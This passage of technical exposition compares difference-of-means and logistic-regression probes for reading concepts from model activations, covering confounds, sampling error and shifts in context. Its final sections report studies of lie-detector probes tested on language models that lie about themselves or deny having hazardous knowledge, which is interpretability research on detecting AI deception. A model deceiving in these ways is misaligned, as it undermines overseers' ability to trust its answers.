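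Haufe and colleagues measured the size of such errors in a simulation with 64 sensors on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%, and the patterns of the signal and the distractor overlapped in one corner. They trained logistic regression to predict the class on 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. The covariance of each sensor with the label, which is proportional to δ, matched the true pattern equally well.

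The penalty probably helped because it moves the weights towards δ. But Haufe and colleagues chose its strength by cross-validation, which selects for accurate prediction rather than agreement with the pattern. All the classifiers also put large weights on a corner that only the distractor reached. These weights were so consistent across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

Dividing each sensor's covariance with the label by the sensor's standard deviation reduced the correlation with the true pattern to 0.87. The division shrank the values in the corner where the signal and the distractor overlapped, because the distractor added variance there. Computing δ on standardised activations has the same drawback.

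As an independent check on real recordings, Haufe and colleagues used an unsupervised method to extract five rhythms from the EEG of a resting person. Physics predicts how the activity of one small source in the brain spreads across the scalp. The best-fitting single source matched each pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with only 0.27 to 0.56.

### Planted concepts in image models

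Neural networks have no comparable physical theory, so Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in images to obtain known directions. They wrote a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group. A third dataset contained computer-generated birds, with each class defined by one body part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape. For each concept, they made pairs of images with and without it and took the difference in activations as the true direction.

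They then compared the difference of means with the weights of several linear classifiers, including logistic regression and a support vector machine, which is fitted to leave a wide margin between the classes. They measured each vector's cosine similarity with the true direction and how well it separated images with the concept from images without it. In VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, the difference of means was closer to the true direction at every layer and on all three datasets. The support vector machine separated the images better. The overall trend was the same for logistic regression and in two other networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

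This test favors the difference of means because the true direction is defined as a difference between activations with and without the concept. It is the right standard for learning how a concept changes the activations, but not for choosing a detector. Pahde and colleagues suggest that classifier weights may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

Classifier weights also depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying a coordinate by γ multiplies the concept's displacement in that coordinate by γ, and the difference of means δ changes in the same way. The weight from unpenalised logistic regression is divided by γ instead, which leaves every score unchanged. For example, suppose the concept displaces two coordinates by (1, 1) and the classifier's weights are also (1, 1). If the first coordinate becomes ten times larger, the displacement is (10, 1) and the weights are (0.1,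 1). The two vectors are now 79° apart, but the classifier is as accurate as before.

At the last convolutional layer of VGG16, rescaling the features before fitting brought the classifiers closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was still closer. Rescaling gives the coordinates similar scales but leaves the correlations between them, so it cannot remove the tilt that a nuisance feature causes.

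The better alignment had a practical benefit in one network. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned the skin-lesion classifiers to depend less on the timestamp direction. They then measured the timestamp's share of the attribution, using a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the output. In VGG16, the share fell from 62% to 54% with the logistic-regression direction and to 26% with the difference of means. The choice hardly mattered in the other two networks, where the shares after correction were 29% with logistic regression and 28% with the difference of means in ResNet18, and 55% and 52% in EfficientNet-B0.

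### How many examples averaging needs

A difference of means removes an independent nuisance feature only up to sampling error. In any finite sample, one class contains slightly more of the nuisance than the other by chance, and that difference stays in δ.

In the two-dimensional example with n examples per class, the error at right angles to the concept has a standard deviation of √(2 × 2.81/n). An error of this size tilts δ by about 21° with 10 examples per class, 7° with 100 and 2° with 1,000. The error tends to lie along the nuisance direction because the activations vary most in that direction, so with very few examples δ can contain a substantial amount of the nuisance feature.

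In a language model, the errors add up over thousands of coordinates. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples drawn independently, and the same covariance in both classes, the expected squared length of the error is

tr(Σ) × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where tr(Σ), the trace of Σ, is the sum of the within-class variances of all the coordinates. Suppose that the squared length of the true δ is a tenth of this sum, and that the variance is spread over many dimensions. The estimated δ would then have a cosine similarity with the true one of about 0.85 with 50 examples per class, and about 0.98 with 500.

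Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse a common set-up with a small, fixed set of concept examples and a growing number N of random examples. They prove that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N for both the difference of means and penalised logistic regression. At any given N, the variance can still differ greatly between the two estimators.

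The 1/N result covers only the variation from the random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau report that concepts in Broden, a widely used image dataset, average about 50 examples each. By the formula above, 50 concept examples contribute an expected squared error of tr(Σ)/50, and adding more random examples does not reduce it.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests how quickly the difference of means converges on 36 datasets. For each dataset, it compares the estimate from random subsets with the estimate from the full set of 500 pairs. The similarity must reach 1 when the subset includes all 500 pairs, so the test can show how quickly the estimate converges but cannot detect an imbalance in the full set.

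Matched pairs avoid sampling error from features that both members share, such as the city's name in the full cities dataset. The countries cancel only approximately, because Marks and Tegmark chose the false ones at random. Their random training split can also separate some pairs, and then the city names don't cancel exactly either.

Researchers can balance a dataset only for the features they think of. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a difference of means can include differences in topic, writing style or length, and that hidden imbalances can remain even in a balanced dataset. It proposes projecting the mean difference onto a subspace that preserves the target class's own variation and suppresses variation shared with other classes. Like the Fisher discriminant, this method uses the spread of the activations to correct the difference of means.

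A larger sample reduces an imbalance in a nuisance feature if the imbalance arose by chance, but not if the feature is a confound because of how researchers chose the examples.

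## Nuisance features correlated with the label

Confounds can enter a dataset without anyone noticing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. The AI texts are more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts are more likely to end in a space. A logistic-regression classifier for this task responded most strongly to punctuation when run on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

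Both the difference of means, δ, and logistic regression can pick up a confound. How much it contributes to δ depends on how unevenly the confound is split between the classes and how far it moves the activations. For logistic regression, the contribution also depends on how reliably the confound predicts the label compared with the concept.

### Size, imbalance and reliability

Suppose an activation is the sum of a concept, a confound and noise:

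h = cu + zv + noise

Here c is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, z is the value of the confound, and u and v are the displacements that the two features produce. If the noise averages to zero in both classes, subtracting the class means gives

δ = 2u + (z̄⁺ − z̄⁻)v

where z̄⁺ and z̄⁻ are the average values of the confound in the positive and negative classes. The unwanted part of δ is therefore the imbalance between the classes multiplied by the confound's displacement. For an independent nuisance feature the imbalance is zero. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula, so δ contains just as much of the confound when the concept alone predicts the label perfectly as when it barely predicts it.

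For example, suppose z is also +1 or −1 and agrees with c in 90% of examples. It then averages 0.8 in the positive class and −0.8 in the negative class, an imbalance of 1.6. Suppose the concept moves activations by 1 along the first axis and the confound moves them by 1.5 along the second, with noise of variance 0.25 on both axes. Then δ = (2, 1.6 × 1.5) = (2, 2.4), which is 50° from the concept direction.

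A typical positive example lies at (1, 1.5), and δ classifies it correctly. A positive example whose confound has the opposite sign lies at (1, −1.5) and scores 2 × 1 + 2.4 × (−1.5) = −1.6, so δ misclassifies it.

The Fisher discriminant also accounts for the spread within each class. The variance along the concept axis is just the noise, 0.25. The variance along the confound axis is 1.5² × (1 − 0.8²) + 0.25 = 1.06, because the confound does not match the label in a tenth of the examples. Dividing each coordinate of δ by its variance gives (8, 2.26), which is only 16° from the concept axis. The example at (1, −1.5) now scores 4.6, which has the correct sign.

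This advantage depends on the noise along the concept axis being low. If that noise has variance 4 instead, δ stays the same but the Fisher discriminant becomes (0.5, 2.26), 78° from the concept. The table also shows how accuracy changes on new data where the confound agrees with the concept only half the time.

| Noise variance along the concept | Direction | Angle from concept | Accuracy at 90% agreement | Accuracy at 50% agreement |
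|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | δ | 50° | 92% | 58% |
| 0.25 | Fisher discriminant | 16° | 98% | 93% |
| 4 | δ | 50° | 85% | 63% |
| 4 | Fisher discriminant | 78° | 90% | 51% |

The Fisher discriminant is more accurate at both noise levels on data like the training data. It would therefore score higher on held-out examples from the same source, even when the concept is noisy and the discriminant has learned little except the confound.

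When the two axes are orthogonal and the noise on them is independent, the Fisher discriminant is closer to the concept than δ if the within-class variance is smaller along the concept than along the confound. If it is larger, δ is closer. In the example, the two directions coincide when the noise along the concept has variance 1.06. Neither estimator is safer in general, and a researcher who has not identified the confound cannot check which case applies.

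Logistic regression gives slightly different directions here, because a confound with two values makes the classes non-Gaussian. A confound that agrees with the label 90% of the time shifts the log-odds of the label by at most log 9, or about 2.2, however large it is in activation space. A typical value of the concept coordinate shifts them by 8 when the noise variance is 0.25, but by 0.5 when it is 4. When the variance is 4, the confound is therefore better evidence of the label than the concept coordinate, and a classifier trained to predict the label relies on it.

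### Large confounds and the L2 penalty

With an L2 penalty, the size of the confound also affects logistic regression. A feature that moves activations a long way needs only a small weight to change the score, so using it adds little to the penalty. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) shows that penalized logistic regression and the maximum-margin classifier both favor high-variance directions for this reason.

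They illustrate the problem with 1,000 simulated examples. The concept feature is close to +1 or −1, and the confound is close to +5 or −5 and agrees with the concept 90% of the time. The other coordinates are noise. The concept feature alone would classify almost every example correctly. But when there were many noise coordinates, logistic regression used the confound for most examples and fitted the rest by combining noise coordinates. Those combinations don't predict the label on new examples, and accuracy fell on test data where the confound was independent of the label.

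The difference of means does no better on these data. In the two informative coordinates it is (2, 8), which is 76° from the concept direction. It therefore misclassifies a typical example whenever the confound does not match the label.

Holstege and colleagues reduce the problem by whitening the activations before fitting, which gives every principal axis the same variance. Whitening restored nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and it still helped considerably when there were more. It doesn't require labels for the confound or knowledge that one exists.

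They also derive the classifier's weights after whitening, in the limit of many examples and even more noise coordinates. With the values from their simulation, the confound affects a typical score only about 2% as much as the concept does. The Fisher discriminant gives the same ratio, so whitening removes the extra reliance on the confound that the penalty caused. But the derivation assumes the concept and the confound are equally noisy relative to their size. If the concept is much noisier, the Fisher discriminant itself relies on the confound, and whitening does not correct that.

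### Planted confounds in language models

The closest thing to a direct comparison on real activations is the experiment by Klein, which resamples training texts to control how often a concept and a nuisance feature agree. It covers four pairs:

- sentiment about a restaurant's service, with sentiment about its food;
- whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with the person's gender;
- sentiment in Amazon reviews, with negation;
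- sentiment in Amazon reviews, with first-person wording.

Klein fitted the difference of means, logistic regression with five penalty strengths, and partial least squares (which builds a predictor from a few directions that covary with the label) to standardised activations at seven layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

To measure how much a probe relies on the nuisance feature, Klein edited texts to change only that feature, for instance by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. The sensitivity is the resulting shift in the probe's score divided by the gap between the two classes. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance feature moves the score as far as changing the concept would. In the two-dimensional example with low noise, the sensitivity is 1.8 for δ and 0.42 for the Fisher discriminant.

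These are the results for logistic regression, with the layer and penalty chosen for accuracy on development data. Each cell gives Qwen's value, then Gemma's.

| Nuisance feature | 50% agreement | 90% agreement | 90% agreement, nuisance direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sentiment | 0.13, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.63 | 0.34, 0.14 |
| Gender | 0.00, −0.01 | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| First-person wording | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.04 |
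| Negation | −0.03, −0.01 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

At 90% agreement, editing only the comments about food in a Qwen review moved its "service" score most of the way to the other class. First-person wording is almost unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, yet it had more influence than negation. The correlation between the two features in the training sample therefore matters more than their correlation in everyday text.

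High accuracy did not reliably indicate low sensitivity to the nuisance feature. Among the Qwen occupation probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, sensitivity to gender ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. Across the four pairs and two models, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38.

Klein does not report the difference of means separately on these texts, so the experiment shows that logistic regression picks up confounds but not which estimator picks up more. A simulation in the same study covers both estimators. With a concept and a confound of equal size on orthogonal axes, sensitivity rose from about 0 at 50% agreement to about 0.75 at 90% for every standard method, where the formula for δ predicts 0.8. The simulated concept was hard to detect through the noise, so logistic regression had no clean signal to use instead of the confound.

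Logistic regression works better when the concept is easy to read and the correlation is moderate. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that controls voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then increased how often certain pairs of values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training set. Logistic-regression probes in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, tracked their own concepts up to a correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond that.

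Two balanced binary features with a correlation of 0.5 agree on 75% of examples. At that correlation in the low-noise example, the Fisher discriminant is 6° from the concept direction and δ is 37° from it. Mueller and colleagues did not include the difference of means in this comparison.

A confound in a steering vector can also change the model's output. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests this with ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. It sorts the examples into five topics and builds two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

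The steering vector, a variant of the difference of means, was the target concept's mean activation minus the average of all the class means. On the skewed data, its cosine similarity with the planted topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English.

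Subtracting the vector's component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, slightly above the score on balanced data. This correction needs topic labels, while the contrastive projection described in the previous section needs only concept labels. The projection reached 0.543, with a cosine similarity of just 0.071 to the topic direction. These results show how much a confound can harm a mean-based vector. The experiment did not test logistic regression, so it is unknown whether a classifier's weights would have steered better.

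Removing a known confound direction works best when it is perpendicular to the concept direction. In the two-dimensional example, removal turns (2, 2.4) into (2, 0), the correct vector. If the two directions were 53° apart, removing the confound would also remove part of the concept, leaving a vector 37° from the concept direction.

### Balancing by design

A researcher who has labels for the confound can instead compute the difference between the means of the positive and negative examples separately for each value of the confound, then average the results. In the two-dimensional example, both differences are (2, 0) in expectation, so the confound no longer contributes to δ. The drawback is that some combinations of label and confound are rare. With 1,000 balanced examples and 90% agreement, only about 50 positive and 50 negative examples have a confound that disagrees with the label. At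 99% agreement, there are about five of each, and their averages are much noisier.

If the dataset is still being built, its designer can add examples in which the confound's correlation with the label is reversed. Marks and Tegmark did this by training on statements together with their negations. They suggest that a model may represent "close association", such as that between Beijing and China, separately from truth. This feature is stronger in true statements about which country a city is in than in false ones, but when the statements are negated, it is stronger in the false ones.

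Let t be the part of δ due to truth and p the part due to close association. If p has the same size in both datasets, the plain statements give δ = t + p and the negated ones give δ = t − p. Pooling equal numbers of both gives the average, t.

The same formulas explain why the two datasets can separate along very different directions. The dot product of t + p and t − p is ‖t‖² − ‖p‖², so the two directions are roughly opposite when the association part is much longer, at right angles when both parts have equal length, and roughly aligned when the truth part is much longer. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark observed all three arrangements in that order from early to later layers. They suggest that the model computes a surface feature like close association first and a more abstract feature like truth later.

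Pooling the plain and negated city statements does not fully cancel the correlation between plausibility and truth, because that correlation is weaker in the negated statements (−0.63) than in the plain ones (0.85). If log probability varies by a similar amount in both datasets, pooling leaves an imbalance of (0.85 − 0.63)/2 = 0.11 on the same scale, about an eighth of that in the plain statements.

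Adding the opposite statements improved average accuracy on datasets that the probes had not trained on. For the city statements, most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words, perhaps because the probes had now seen the word "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although number comparisons look nothing like most of the test statements. Familiarity with the wording cannot explain this second gain, so it is better evidence that opposites cancel a confound. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified the statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, whichever estimator Marks and Tegmark used.

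They also tested whether a direction for plausible text could replace one for truth. They trained probes on non-factual passages whose last token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. The probes did well on the plain Spanish statements, where the correlation between truth and probability is 0.95. The probes did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where the correlation is negative.

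Balancing removes a confound from δ, but the confound remains as an independent nuisance feature and can still affect scores along δ. In the restaurant reviews, Klein found a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 between the directions for service and food sentiment. This overlap roughly predicted how much the score along δ would change when the food comments were edited, even when service and food sentiment were uncorrelated in the training data.

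### When the data cannot identify the concept

If the confound matches the label in every training example, neither estimator can distinguish it from the concept. In the low-noise example, δ becomes (2, 3) and the within-class variance is 0.25 along both axes. The Fisher discriminant then points in the same direction as δ, 56° from the concept. Both directions misclassify a typical example whose confound is reversed. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the data would look identical if the second axis represented the concept and the first the confound.

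Mueller and colleagues note that separating two perfectly correlated concepts requires further assumptions. In principle, a few examples in which the concepts differ are enough to separate them. But a researcher can only collect such examples after thinking of the confound, and a confound that nobody considered may be almost perfectly correlated with the label in an otherwise balanced dataset.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found this problem in truth probes. They trained logistic regression on the datasets of cities and Spanish words, including the negated statements, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested the probe on answers where being true conflicted with following an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and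 "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format.

The probe's AUROC was 0.070, so it nearly always gave the higher score to the false answer that followed the instruction. A version trained on the same statements, formatted as chat replies, scored 0.105. Both probes did well on a test where truth conflicted with likelihood, with AUROCs of 0.982 and 1.000. Negation reverses the relation between truth and plausibility, but it does not create examples where telling the truth means disobeying an instruction.

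The solution was again to add examples that break the correlation. Von Klinski and colleagues included yes/no questions with an instruction to always give the wrong answer, and labeled each answer by whether it was factually correct. They also added statements about chemical element symbols. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on both tests.

An earlier probe that subtracts activations had the same problem. It takes the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which is a difference of means with one example per class. Its AUROC on the instruction test was 0.046. This shows that both estimators can fail, but not which is more vulnerable, because they were trained on entirely different data.

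Another way to look for unexpected confounds is to break δ into components. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired similar activations from unsafe and safe responses, then used the differences to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each vector into a few components from a learned set. The difference of means for unsafe responses included components related to rejecting requests, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

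This kind of inspection requires deciding which components are irrelevant. In *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this. It classified more than 93.6% of the features in steering vectors from 50 training pairs as irrelevant to the target behaviour. With so few pairs, many of these features may reflect chance imbalances rather than confounds.

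## Transfer to contexts outside the training data

A probe can fail on a new topic or format even if its training data contained no confound. Logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant gain accuracy by subtracting nuisance features, and how much they subtract depends on how those features varied in the training data. If the features vary differently in a new context, the subtraction can add errors. The difference of means makes no such correction, so it is less accurate on data like the training data, but its accuracy depends less on the nuisance features varying in the same way.

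### When the nuisance moves

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class means are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an independent nuisance varies along (0.6, 0.8). On examples from the same source, the Fisher discriminant, (2.81, −1.92), is about 95% accurate, and the difference of means δ is about 78% accurate.

Suppose that in a new context the nuisance lies along (0.6, −0.8), but the class means, noise and nuisance strength stay the same. Without refitting, the Fisher discriminant's accuracy falls to 66%, while the difference of means stays at 78%.

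Ignoring noise, a positive example with a nuisance strength of −1 has activation (0.4, −0.8) in the training context. Its Fisher score is 2.81 × 0.4 + (−1.92) × (−0.8) = 2.66, which has the correct sign. In the new context, the activation is (0.4, 0.8) and the score is −0.41, so the discriminant misclassifies the example. The first coordinate is the same in both contexts, so δ classifies the example correctly in both.

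In the training data, one unit of nuisance moved the Fisher score by only 0.15, because the contributions of the two coordinates almost cancelled. In the new context, the contributions add up to 3.22, more than the distance from a class mean to the boundary (2.81).

The correction does not fail under every change, as these results for the same two directions show.

| Nuisance in the new context | Accuracy of δ | Accuracy of Fisher discriminant |
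|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 78% | 95% |
| Same direction, twice as strong | 66% | 94% |
| Absent | 98% | 95% |
| Along (0.6, −0.8) | 78% | 66% |
| Along (0, 1), at right angles to the concept | 98% | 75% |

The correction still helps if the nuisance keeps its direction, and it helps more when the nuisance gets stronger. It can also help when the direction changes. For a nuisance with a standard deviation of 2, the Fisher discriminant beats δ whenever the nuisance lies between about 1° and 70° from the concept, on the same side as in training (where the angle was 53°). The last row is the worst case for the correction, because the nuisance no longer affects δ but the discriminant still gives the second coordinate a large weight.

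The regularised estimators fall between difference of means and logistic regression. At λ = 2, accuracy is 90% in the training context and 70% with the nuisance along (0.6, −0.8). At λ = 10, these accuracies are 82% and 74%. A stronger penalty lowers accuracy in the training context but gives some protection against this kind of change.

More generally, suppose the classes in the new context are Gaussian with mean difference δ′ and shared covariance Σ′. A probe w then has

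AUROC = Φ(w·δ′ / √(2wᵀΣ′w))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is the gap between the classes along w, and the denominator measures the spread of the scores. A change in covariance affects only the denominator. It can push the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, because w·δ is positive for δ itself and for every other direction in the family. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore means that the class difference itself has changed, through a confound that reversed or a concept that the model represents differently in the new context.

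A shift that moves all activations by the same amount is less serious because it adds the same constant to every score. This can greatly reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold but leaves AUROC unchanged. Marks and Tegmark avoid the problem by centring each dataset before applying a probe.

The simplest case of a stable covariance is a test set from the same source as the training set. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares probes on a random 80–20 split of true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, and the difference of means did reasonably well. Accuracy on such a split doesn't show how well a probe works in new contexts, so Bajwa and Poesio made out-of-distribution transfer their main test of a probe.

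### The early comparisons

Marks and Tegmark tested their city and number probes on all their other datasets, including some made of compound statements ("It is the case both that ... and that ...") and some less tidy ones, such as claims about companies. On average, the difference of means was less accurate than logistic regression in LLaMA-2-7B and about as accurate in the 13B and 70B models.

The gap at 7B may reflect how that model arranges its activations. In Marks and Tegmark's plots of the number comparisons, the 7B model's activations clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty", while the 13B model's separated by whether the statement was true. Such large nuisance features add spread to the scores along δ, so a classifier that subtracts them does better if they vary similarly in the test data. Marks and Tegmark did not test this explanation.

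An average over datasets also hides how uneven transfer is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of their published accuracies for the difference of means with a "transfer floor", the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the wording of the same training statements. Probes fitted on the city statements and their negations scored 0.96 (13B) and 0.99 (70B) on negated statements about Spanish words, against a floor of 0.50. Probes fitted on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 (13B) and 0.55 (70B) on "smaller than" statements, against a floor of 0.00. An accuracy of 0.07 means that the probe reversed nearly every answer. Covariance shift cannot cause such a reversal, so the direction in the 13B model must have tracked something that flips between "larger" and "smaller".

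Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researchers fitted probes on the easiest questions that mention Alice and tested whether the probes still tracked the correct answer on the hardest questions that mention Bob.

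Each probe's score is the fraction of the gap it closed. A score of 0 corresponds to a probe that has learned Bob's answers (average AUROC 0.53), and a score of 1 to a probe fitted on the correct answers in Alice's prompts (0.87). On average, the difference of means closed 0.69 of the gap, logistic regression 0.68 and the Fisher discriminant 0.60.

The near tie between the first two conceals a consistent split between tasks:

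| Task | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Subtraction | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Multiplication | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Modular addition | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Squares | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Science questions | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The difference of means did better than logistic regression on all five arithmetic tasks and worse on the four others. (In two more tasks, the scores are meaningless because the 0 and 1 marks nearly coincide.) One possible reason for its advantage in arithmetic is that the prompts all share a rigid form and hard questions differ from easy ones mainly in the size of the numbers, so the correction that logistic regression fits to small numbers may not suit large ones. Mallen and colleagues report that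 the difference of means generalised better from easy to hard questions, but not from Alice to Bob.

The ranking also depended on how the models were fine-tuned and which activations the estimators received. The main results come from models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, logistic regression led by 0.63 to 0.57. It also led when they gave both estimators the activations after "True" and after "False" for each question, and its score of 0.75, against 0.72, was the best result in the study.

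*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a LessWrong post, covers the widest range of data. It fits about 1,500 probes, one for each combination of eight probing methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat, and tests each probe on every dataset. The topics include film reviews, news, school science and Spanish words. A probe's score on a dataset is its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by any probe fitted on that dataset.

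The probe that transferred best was a difference of means from layer 21, trained on questions about the category of an encyclopedia entry. On average, it recovered 92.8% of the accuracy of the best probe for each dataset. But most methods did nearly as well, so this is weak evidence for the difference of means over logistic regression. The score also overstates how well weak probes do on difficult datasets. If the best probe for a two-way question is only 60% accurate, random guessing recovers 83% of its accuracy.

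The Fisher discriminant was the one clear outlier. It beat the difference of means on the datasets it was fitted to but did much worse on others. A commenter who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* reported the same result.

Comparing these two probes isolates the effect of the covariance correction, and the results are what we would expect under covariance shift. The Fisher discriminant performed better on the training dataset, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that Σ was poorly estimated. A poor estimate is plausible, because the post fits each probe on 400 questions and the activations have 5,120 coordinates, but it should also hurt performance on the training dataset.

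### Medical questions in four registers

These comparisons change several parts of the context at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed only the register. They paired each of 500 medical licensing exam questions once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. They had a language model rewrite every pair as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note full of abbreviations, and casual internet writing. They then asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct.

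They fitted both estimators on 400 of the textbook questions, using the activation at the last token of the question, and repeated the comparison at the first token of the model's answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

| Register | Last question token: logistic regression | Last question token: δ | First answer token: logistic regression | First answer token: δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
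| Textbook (training register) | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| Average | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.652 | 0.679 |

At the last question token, the two estimators were almost tied on average. Logistic regression scored slightly higher in three registers, while δ scored much higher on clinical notes, where it led in all four models. For the three rewritten registers, these scores include questions whose textbook version was in the training set. When Mishra and colleagues restricted the test to unseen questions, δ's lead on clinical notes grew to 0.070. On those questions, logistic regression averaged 0.095 below its textbook score across the three rewritten registers, and δ averaged 0.075 below its own.

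The trade-off is clearer at the answer token, where logistic regression leads difference of means by 0.072 on the register it was fitted to and trails it on all the others.

Mishra and colleagues attribute the result on clinical notes to the L2 penalty, which they think makes logistic regression depend too much on the textbook data. But a stronger penalty moves the weights towards a multiple of δ, so it should make the two probes behave more alike. The covariance correction is a more likely cause. Clinical notes consist of fragments and abbreviations, so features such as sentence length and vocabulary probably vary very differently there than in prose. Refitting the probe with several penalty strengths would show whether the penalty is responsible, but Mishra and colleagues used only one setting (C = 1).

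Training logistic regression on an equal mix of all four registers, instead of only textbook questions, raised its AUROC on clinical notes by about 0.08, close to the 0.070 gained by switching to δ. The covariance estimated from the mixed data already includes the variation of clinical notes. Unlike switching to δ, mixing requires labelled examples from the new register.

The study also tested logistic regression on a larger shift than the change of register. On MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, its AUROC fell by 0.21. Mishra and colleagues did not report results for the difference of means on this dataset, so we do not know whether its AUROC would have fallen less.

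### Added premises and unfamiliar lies

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, fitted probes in Llama-2-7B on statements that appeared alone, then tested them on the same kind of statement after a relevant premise. They used EntailmentBank, which contains answers to school science questions with supporting facts, and SNLI, which contains descriptions of pictures, such as "The children are wet" after the premise "Four children are playing in some water".

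They also fitted probes on statements with the premise included, which shows how much the mismatch lowers accuracy. The accuracies below are for each probe's best layer, and every test included a premise.

| Dataset | Estimator | Fitted without premises | Fitted with premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| EntailmentBank | Difference of means | 0.89 | 0.89 |
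| SNLI | Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SNLI | Difference of means | 0.88 | 0.94 |

When the contexts differ, logistic regression does better on EntailmentBank and difference of means does better on SNLI. But the mismatch hurts logistic regression more on both datasets. It drops three points on EntailmentBank, where difference of means drops none, and ten points on SNLI, where difference of means drops six. Logistic regression stays ahead on EntailmentBank because it started more than three points ahead.

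Covariance shift may explain only part of the loss on SNLI. The wording of its statements partly gives away whether they are true, so both probes could have picked up this confound, and Schouten and colleagues found signs that logistic regression did. They also fitted logistic regression on the differences between affirmed and negated versions of each statement, which removes whatever the two versions share, so the comparison involves more than the choice of estimator.

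*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) provides the clearest result in favour of logistic regression. They fitted probes for deception on honest answers and fabrications, then tested them on four other situations, in which a model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, denies knowing the user's gender, gives wrong answers to questions about dangerous biology or hacking, or denies having hazardous knowledge. Averaged over the four tests and two layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.47 and the difference of means 0.41. They conclude that the difference of means was generally the weakest of the structured probes they tried, which also included quadratic and two-dimensional ones.

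Almost all of this gap comes from the first situation, where logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.84 at the two layers and the difference of means scored 0.62 and 0.44. Over the other three situations, their averages are 0.36 and 0.37. When the model denied having hazardous knowledge, neither probe scored above 0.19 at either layer, so both usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers. When both probes get the order wrong like this, the difference between their scores is little evidence of which is the better detector.

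A second model, Gemma-2-27B, gave a similar but weaker result. Logistic regression averaged 0.50 and the difference of means 0.46 on ordinary activations. After Moustafa and colleagues passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, both methods averaged 0.48.

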